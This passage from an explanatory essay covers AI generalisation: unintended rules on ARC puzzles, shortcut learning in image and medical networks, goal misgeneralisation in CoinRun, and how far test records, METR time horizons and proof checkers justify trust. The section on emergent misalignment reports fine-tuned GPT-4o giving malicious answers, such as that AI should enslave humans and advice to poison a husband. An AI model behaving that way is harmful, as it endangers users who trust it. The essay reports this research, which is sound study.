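| Unintended but fits the examples | 20.9% | 3.2% |
| Does not fit the examples | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The figure was about 32% when o3 worked without code, which is also when it scored highest. The stated rules seem to reflect how the models got their answers, since over 90% of the answers the team checked matched the rule given.

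The human figures are less certain. They come from an earlier study that recorded rules only for right answers, and nearly a fifth of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving out the unclassified rules raises the human figure from 7% to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, because someone can find the right rule and describe it badly, but the size of the gap is still uncertain. The two groups also worked from different material. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would start using the order of the digits too, though it would be surprising if none did.

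An unintended rule can be reasonable. A model that receives only numbers can use the fact that one colour has a larger number than another, and nothing in the prompt marks the numbering as arbitrary. But a rule that depends on the numbering would give a different answer if somebody renumbered the colours, so it is less useful in new cases. Some other unintended rules didn't involve the numbering. In a puzzle with overlapping shapes, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape by how thinly its cells filled the space it occupied. That worked for the examples and the test, but would fail if the bottom shape were densely drawn.

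With pictures, the error went the other way. Accuracy collapsed, although the models often knew the rule:

| Model with pictures and code | Right answers | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors like these in about half of o3's answers and more than three-quarters of Gemini's. A model can therefore find the right rule and still score poorly. Judging by scores alone would overestimate how often these models used the intended concepts in text and underestimate it in pictures.

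### One puzzle tested ten times

A model that has the wrong rule may still solve one test grid, but it probably won't solve all ten. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used this idea in ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Programs generated the tasks, and people checked that the examples determined the rule. Each task has three worked examples and ten test grids.

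The team tested only reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, so the results don't cover the leading commercial models. The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. If it had a 63.5% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of tasks. So it handled some rules reliably and others poorly.

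It did best on tasks about finding a centre (83%) and far worse on counting (33%) and on judging whether things are the same (36%). Quine pointed out that being able to tell apples from other things doesn't mean being able to count them or to recognise the same one again. Given these scores, his point applies to some extent to current models. However, the tasks don't isolate those abilities. The counting tasks show each count as coloured bars or stripes laid over the original grid. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that this format may be more complex than the separate bars typical of ConceptARC, and rarer in the models' training data.

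They also trained a much smaller network, with about 18 million weights, only on these tasks. With three examples of each task, it got 17.6% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples, those figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%, higher than for any of the large models that had seen only three. The network could learn the rules but needed more experience to do so, a difference that matters under Chollet's definition.

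Finally, the team looked at how the models represented the tasks internally. They took two tasks that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and a third that used a different one, then checked whether the two with the same operation were closer together than a pair with different operations. This would happen half the time by chance. In one of Qwen3.5-27B's middle layers it happened 73% of the time, and 72% when the compared tasks looked alike. Grouping tasks by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", instead of by operation gave 64.5%.

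The models therefore represented tasks that look quite different as similar, though the similarity was more in what the solver must do than in what the designers had in mind. Mondorf and colleagues didn't change these representations to see whether the answers changed, so they can't say that the models used them to solve the tasks.

### Potemkin understanding

Someone who can define a haiku can usually also recognise one, write one, and fix one that has a syllable too many, so a short exam can be a reasonable test of what a person knows. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues pointed out that inferring understanding from an exam depends on how people misunderstand concepts, and that models may misunderstand them differently. They used the term "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Russian story, for cases where a model answers the exam question correctly but can't use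 the concept in related ways that anyone who understood the question could.

PotARCin applies this idea to ARC. For each puzzle, a model must do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax's M2.5, all from the generation before GPT-6 Astra. On 400 published puzzles, they produced the right output grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. The difference between these two rates was 25 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

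Some of this drop comes simply from requiring five passes instead of one. A system that passed each test 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 33% of the time. To find out how much the variety of uses mattered, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. GPT-5.4 failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given five different tests, and 20.2% of the time when given a typical single test five times. So most of those failures look like ordinary unreliability, and only a small part comes from having to use the rule in a new way.

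The study also found that when a model had written a correct program and then got another test wrong, its answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time on the published puzzles. The figure is low partly because of how the team selected the cases, since a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. Still, it shows that the model had stated the right rule and failed to follow it, as people also do, rather than faithfully applying a mistaken one.

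PotARCin doesn't compare the models with people, and that comparison would help most here. Two or three members of the research team tried each new puzzle, not counting its author, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one of them found the right output. Nobody measured how often people could pass all five tests. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings. The results show that one correct grid is weak evidence of a reliable and flexible grasp of a rule, but they don't show that people with the same score would grasp it better.

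### The sceptics' predictions

Chollet designed ARC to be hard for systems that only retrieve or interpolate what they've learned, and for five years language models did badly at it. The prediction that they couldn't infer a new rule from a few examples has now failed for reasoning models, but it may still hold for models that answer without first working through a problem. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, those models were still poor at ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

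The same paper claims that reasoning models succeed only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and a program can check their answers exactly, while human reasoning has no such limits. GPT-6 Astra's success doesn't settle this, because a program can check exactly whether a player has won a game, and developers can build as many such games as they like for training models. A better test would use new problems in fields where nobody can write a reliable checker.

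It is also untested whether the newest models rely on unintended rules as often as o3 did. The ConceptARC study used models from 2025, Mondorf and colleagues used open models, and PotARCin used commercial models from early 2026. None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra. Better scores alone won't show whether this has changed, because more than a quarter of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or didn't fit the examples.

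Chollet's own comparison is also incomplete. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs once a game begins, and Astra now needs fewer than most of the people tested. Under his full definition, the score should also account for what shaped each player before the game. This includes an unknown amount of training for Astra, whereas a person has had a childhood of handling objects and an evolutionary history before that. There is no agreed way to measure these on the same scale.

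## When an unintended rule fits the training data

In the grid puzzles, a model could reach the right answer by a rule that the puzzle's author never intended. The same happens with photographs, medical scans and video games. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source but fails on data from elsewhere.

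### Cows on grass

Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. In 99 of every 100 training photographs, the animal is a cow on grass or a camel on sand. In the remaining one, it is a cow on sand or a camel on grass. A network that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, is right 99% of the time. If a wildlife park then uses the network on photographs in which only half the animals appear against their usual background, it is right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

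Developers normally hold back some photographs to test a network. If they choose these at random, about 1 in 100 will have the unusual background, so the network will score about 99% on the test too. A second network that has learned what the animals look like, but misjudges 3% of photographs because the animal is small or half hidden, would score lower, at about 97%.

| What the network uses | Training | Test | Wildlife park |
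|---|---|---|---|
| The background | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| The animal | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Anyone who chose between the two networks by test score would choose the wrong one. In a test with 1,000 photographs, about 10 have the unusual background. The first network gets all 10 wrong and the second gets nearly all of them right, but this changes the overall score by only about one percentage point. Someone would have to suspect the background already to look at those 10 separately.

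Training does little to correct the problem. Once the network uses the background, its loss is low on 99 of every 100 photographs, and a flexible network can memorise the remaining one, just as networks have memorised randomly labelled data. It would then score 100% in training but still be right only half the time at the park.

Geirhos and colleagues produced such a shortcut by training a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved. It had learned to classify by position, whereas people usually use shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller. A convolutional network could not have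 used position in this way, so a network's design partly determines which shortcuts it can learn.

### Blurred backgrounds, hospitals and elephant skin

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told VentureBeat about a network she and her colleagues had examined that sorted photographs by whether they contained an animal. In the training photographs with animals, the camera had focused on the animal and left the background blurred. The photographs without animals had no blur, and the network had learned to detect blur.

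Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reported a more serious example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The team measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

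A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ignored everything else, would have an AUC of about 0.86. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. In 73% of pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, the program would therefore rank the image with pneumonia higher. In another 25%, both images come from the same source, and it would be right half the time. The hospital was also easy to recognise, and a network trained to do so was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources.

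The network trained on both sources to detect pneumonia had these results:

| New images from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both sources mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Hospitals in Indiana, absent from training | 0.815 |

The score on the mixture is much higher than on either source alone, because recognising the hospital helps only in the mixture. The team confirmed this by resampling the data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the score on the mixture was higher than with equal rates, but the score on the Indiana data did not improve.

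The network in this study learned something about pneumonia as well as about hospitals, and both improved its score on the mixed test data. In Indiana it did better than networks trained on either source alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, although the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they cite the study as a case in which a network predicted pneumonia without learning much about it.

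A shortcut can also use a real property of the object. Standard image networks of the late 2010s relied on texture and largely ignored overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with elephant skin, which such networks label "elephant". Texture is enough to classify most ordinary photographs, so training did not require the networks to use shape as well.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) concluded from evidence like this that networks "don't learn the concepts we are trying to teach them" but learn shortcuts instead. The examples support this for particular networks and tasks, but it is wrong as a general claim because some networks have learned exact rules, such as one that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours.

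### Equal scores, different rules

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem they called underspecification. They trained several networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks scored almost equally on the ordinary test but differently on harder ones. With eye scans, for example, their scores varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

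In the cows and camels example, suppose a third network uses the animal in 80% of photographs, chosen without regard to difficulty, and the background in the other 20%. It scores 97.4% on the test, compared with 97% for the network that always uses the animal. That 0.4-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the developer can't tell from the test which network she has. At the wildlife park, however, the third network scores only 87.6%.

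### Patterns that people do not use

The photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a network make a mistake, usually too slightly for people to notice. The attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score for "gibbon" and change it slightly in the direction that raises the score. Gradient descent uses the same kind of slope to change the weights. These small changes to the pixels add up. If the score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph, and every weight were 1 or −1, changing each number by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the score by about 31.

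In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. In one experiment, they altered photographs of each class so that a trained network would assign them to the next class on a list, then labelled them as that class. A photograph of a dog still looked like a dog, but it now contained a faint pattern that the network associated with frogs, and its label was "frog". The team trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

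A person who learned from this collection would call every dog a frog. The new network was right more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Every visible animal had the wrong label, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns. These patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs, or they would not have helped.

Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year that he could construct adversarial examples without such useful patterns, so some adversarial examples are just faults in a network. Both results can be right because they concern different alterations.

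Philosophers disagree about whether using a faint but predictive pattern is a mistake. Buckner suggested in 2020 that these patterns might be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. An artefact comes from the way an instrument interacts with the world. It can mislead people, but it can also inform them once they understand it.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, also allows that a network may rely on features that generalise well but for which nobody has a concept. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended movements. Researchers use the horse's name for systems that succeed by using a misleading cue, the opposite of the case that worries Boge. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, illustrates his concern. In a 2020 competition, it predicted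 about two-thirds of the structures as accurately as experiments could determine them, yet its success did not directly explain how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

Whether it is a mistake to rely on a pattern depends on whether the pattern will still go with the label where people use the system, not on whether the pattern is familiar. The data may support an unfamiliar rule just as well as a familiar one, as with Goodman's "green" and "grue". A faint pattern in photographs of frogs may be reliable until someone adds it to a photograph of a dog. If the network's job is to say which animal is in the picture, "frog" is then the wrong answer, however useful the pattern was before. When a network makes predictions about proteins, no adversary is adding patterns, and researchers can check the predictions by experiment.

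### Large pretrained models

The early cases mostly involve networks trained for one narrow task. Developers of large models first train them on very large, general datasets, which include many images of cows on beaches. This variety might have removed shortcuts, but Geirhos and colleagues expected larger datasets to still contain many.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models that accept both images and text. They started with multiple-choice questions about real photographs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and looked for misleading cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. For each of 124 cues, they also generated ten new pictures containing it. Some of the results were:

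| Model | Real photographs with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the real photographs, but the team chose them from GPT-4o's mistakes, so they are unusually hard for any model with similar weaknesses. The generated pictures are better evidence because the team also made matching pictures without the misleading cue. They kept a question only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher on the pictures without it. These results still show only how badly a misleading cue can affect a model, not how often such cues occur. GPT-4o made 11,225 errors on 55,911 questions, and the strict checks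 traced only 124 of those errors to shortcuts.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. Further training on the generated pictures raised one small model's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of cue that were absent from its training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to avoid shortcuts and attend to the whole scene. The most obvious answer to every training question was wrong, so it may also have learned a new shortcut, which is to reject obvious answers. That could explain why its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, though the team thinks the fall shows how much models normally gain from shortcuts.

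Models also differ in how much they rely on a given cue. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured this for 30 models by pasting a word onto photographs that did not contain the object it named. The models that relied most on the pasted word were also more likely to report an object when a real photograph showed only its name on a handwritten sticker. Models that relied heavily on context were more likely to report objects that were absent from unedited photographs. But on another test, a model's general tendency to answer "yes" predicted its errors better than its reliance on context did.

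Language models can also learn shortcuts from text. If most training questions about geography have the same grammatical form, a model can use the form to guess the subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on such links between form and subject, and do worse when a familiar form appears with a different subject. The study did not test reasoning models, and it could not establish whether GPT-4o and Llama 4 had been trained on the data that contained the links.

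*TopoPerception* (2025) points out that the wording of a question in a vision test may contain enough information to answer it. For example, someone asked the colour of the banana in a photograph can say "yellow" without looking. A high score on such questions does not show that a model has used the image.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An unintended rule can also govern a system's actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent, a program that chooses actions, in the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the team moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

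"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues (2022) use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than the intended goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent wants anything. The term applies when the agent's actions are easier to explain as pursuing some reward than as the output of an arbitrary program.

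The problem can be hard to see from the number of coins collected. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the collected coins probably just happened to lie in the agent's path.

More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. So the number of exceptions needed to eliminate a shortcut depends on the task.

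In another maze, training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training levels fitted "yellow thing" and "line" equally well, so this choice is an error only if the designers meant "line".

### Bad code and broad misconduct

The CoinRun agent learned a rule tied too closely to its training levels, but training can also affect far more of a model's behaviour than anyone intended. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then produced insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to *Los humanos deberían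 ser esclavizados por la IA* by the Spanish broadcaster laSexta.

It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. These included the claim that AI should enslave humans, and advice to a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. Such answers made up about 20% of its responses to a selected set of questions and 5.9% of its responses to a larger set, while the original model almost never gave them. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model.

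Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described the comparison experiments in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code caused almost none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. The misalignment therefore came from training the model to give flawed code to users who did not know about the flaws, rather than from the flawed code itself. The misaligned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its ability to refuse.

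The model generalised more widely than intended. The 6,000 examples fit both the rule "harm the user when writing code" and the rule "harm the user". The size principle, by which three Dalmatians favour the narrow meaning of "fep", does not apply because the researchers chose the requests, and the training only made the answers more probable given those requests. Both rules give the same answers to requests for code, so the examples did not favour the narrow one.

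Evans suggests that each training step makes the model slightly more malicious in general, because a malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code and no training example pushes the other way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the general rule more easily than the narrow one, as would be expected if training favours simple functions. Zhang's team tried different training schedules for a model learning to give risky financial advice, but found none that confined the change to financial advice and taught the advice equally well.

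In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and all became broadly misaligned. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers in several fields did too. The team found that a pattern of activity in GPT-4o associated with toxic characters in text had become stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the misaligned ones.

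These interventions are good evidence that the models had an internal representation linking bad car advice to other harmful behaviour. In that sense, emergent misalignment involves abstraction. People might also say that insecure code and poisoned muffins both harm someone who trusts the assistant. The researchers had not expected the training to affect everything the models associated with such harm.

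The strength of emergent misalignment varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models whose training data was half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Five showed almost no emergent misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. The ordinary conversations probably supplied the examples that Evans says were missing. Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect of insecure code by training on 200 harmless examples.

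### People's shortcuts

People and other animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling similar colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. A student who memorises a textbook can do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who understands the subject. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people often care more about food and love. That comparison is looser, because no designer intended people to want descendants.

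People and networks therefore both take shortcuts, but often different ones. People recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but removing those surroundings affects their answers much less than a network's. People also classify the cat with elephant skin as a cat, and they don't notice the faint patterns in the frog experiment. A network trained only on images, in turn, can't use the smell of paint as a shortcut.

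In 2020 Geirhos and other colleagues compared which pictures people and networks got wrong. If two observers are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. They will therefore agree on 68% by chance, and only agreement beyond that suggests a shared strategy. Networks of quite different designs agreed with one another far more than chance predicts, but they agreed with people only slightly more than chance predicts. A follow-up in 2021 found that the best networks could match or beat people on many kinds of distorted picture. Networks trained on much larger collections also made errors more like people's, though a substantial difference remained.

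## Grounds for trusting a system on new cases

Trusting a system on a new case means relying on its answer before anyone knows whether the answer is right. This is reasonable only with some evidence about the new case. The network that used grass to tell cows from camels showed that a good score on old cases may not provide that evidence. The evidence could be a record of successful tests, a check on each answer, knowledge of how the system works, or similarity between its concepts and human ones.

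### A clean record

Suppose a system has passed n tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

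The confidence level describes the testing method, not any one system. If a company tests 100 systems that each fail 0.1% of the time, about five will pass all 3,000 tests by luck. If it then advertises those five, they will look better than the rest, though they fail just as often. The tests also have to be independent. Ten questions reworded 300 times each make 3,000 tests, but they may provide little more evidence than ten, and passing ten tests is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

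The bound applies only to cases like those in the tests. Suppose a program reads handwritten cheques and always misreads a 7 with a bar through it, which appears on one cheque in 10,000. The program has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and the bound of 0.1% is correct, since the program's failure rate is 0.01%. If the bank then opens branches in a country where a fifth of cheques contain a barred 7, the program will fail on 20% of the cheques there.

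If no kind of case is more than k times as common in the new place as in the tests, the failure rate there is at most k times the rate in the tests. With a test failure rate of 0.1% and a k of 10, the new rate is at most 1%. Barred 7s are 2,000 times as common in the new place, so the bound is 200%, which rules nothing out. If a kind of case could never have appeared in the tests, no value of k works and the rule gives no bound. Using the rule also requires knowing which kinds of case matter, and nobody at the bank had thought about the 7s.

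*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the mathematical theories of generalisation, which mostly assume that new data resemble the training data and offer no general guarantee when they don't. A system's past performance also stops being good grounds for trust once the system is changed. For instance, training GPT-4o further on insecure code was enough to change how it answered questions about marriage.

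### Able but not dependable

A system that often fails can still be very capable. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software and that their length is based on how long experts take to do them. A curve then relates task length to the system's chance of success. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts that the system will succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Both refer to how long the task takes a person, not how long the system works on it.

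In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest METR's tasks could reliably measure at the time. The 80% horizon was much shorter. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon* gives it as three hours and six minutes, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it as four hours.

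The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and s is the steepness. If h is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, s is about 0.84, and the curve reaches 99% at a task length of about four minutes. With an 80% horizon of four hours, it reaches 99% at about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

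The four minutes are only an illustration, and even the published horizons are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so the curve is a poor guide in that range. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Neither problem removes the difference between what Mythos could do half the time and what it could do most of the time.

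A system with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Some open models were similarly uneven on ConceptARC-100, handling certain rules consistently and others badly. A user who could identify the tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeded could rely on it for those. But METR normally runs each task only six times, and six successes on a task are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% on it.

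*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

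Everyday work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear criteria for success and, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, are seldom punishing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider would finish sooner. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

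### Checking the answer

Someone who can check an answer completely doesn't need to trust whatever produced it. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

With such a checker, even a very unreliable system is useful. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some theorem in one attempt out of 50. In 150 independent attempts, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, and the checker discards the failures. Without the checker, people would have to take each answer on trust, and a 2% success rate would be far too low for that.

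OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that an internal version of Astra found in the summer of 2026, each with a Lean proof. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. Knowing that number would help predict whether the model could solve an eleventh problem, but the validity of the ten proofs does not depend on it.

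In October 2026 OpenAI published another 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs, and OpenAI said that the results without them could contain errors. Readers can accept the formalised results because a proof checker has verified them. For the others, they have only the model's track record to go on until an expert has read them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that proofs for similar research problems are hard to verify without expert review.

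A checker can also verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read. The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians need to confirm such a major claim, but once they had run the checker, they would mainly have to read the theorem's statement, definitions and assumptions.

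People would have to read the formal statements carefully, because the checker verifies only that a proof is valid for the statement as written. In a Lean community (2022) discussion, a user noticed that one formal version of an algebra problem had "f" where it should have had "g". The slip made the problem much easier, and OpenAI's proof was valid for the easier problem. A checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. According to Scientific American, experts complained that two of the ten results from the summer drew on earlier ideas without proper citation.

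Most work has no check of this kind. Software tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, so a program that passes them all may still fail on others. To check a summary of a 300-page report for omissions, someone has to read the report. A doctor may learn months later that a diagnosis was wrong, or never learn it if the patient recovers anyway. People can disagree for years about whether a firm hired the right person or a scientist chose the right question. Checking is easier in software than in most fields, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that even there, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A check also has to come before the harm, so a passenger who notices an error only when the car swerves has noticed it too late.

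### Knowing how the system works

An engineer who knows how a bridge's steel carries weight doesn't have to test it with every possible combination of lorries. The equivalent for a network would be a demonstration that it computes the right function for every input in a stated range. Researchers came close to this with the network that added numbers on a 113-hour clock, but a computer could also have checked all its sums. Such a demonstration would be far more useful for a network that added two 20-digit binary numbers, which has about a trillion possible inputs. Anyone who had shown that this network carries digits correctly at every position could trust it on pairs that no one had tested.

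In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks for keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft. For example, they proved that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead and within a certain range of distances. The proof covered every position and speed that fit this description, rather than a sample of them. But each network had only 300 hidden units, and each proof covered a single property.

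The causal tests that researchers use on larger networks support weaker conclusions, because swapping internal results between runs shows only which method the network used on the inputs tested. Claims about other inputs are inferred from a sample, so the 3/n bound applies again. After 3,000 successful swaps on random inputs, the network could still be using another method on up to 0.1% of such inputs, and on any proportion of inputs of another kind. For example, it may contain both the right rule and a shortcut that takes over when a certain cue appears.

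Many tasks also lack an exact specification. Correct addition is easy to define, but nobody can write down what counts as good advice for every patient, so there is no exact statement to prove about a network that gives medical advice.

Partly understanding how a system works gives better grounds for withdrawing trust than for granting it. If a hospital discovers that its pneumonia network responds to where an X-ray was taken, it has good reason not to use the network elsewhere, even if it understands nothing else about the network. Finding that the network responds to cloudy patches in the lungs would be encouraging, but the network might also respond to where the X-ray was taken.

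### Likeness to human concepts

If a system divided up the world as people do, people could often predict its answers without testing it or looking inside it. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and AI can work together effectively if the results of generalising match human concepts, even if the process differs. People also need some way to assess a system's answers and the reasons behind them.

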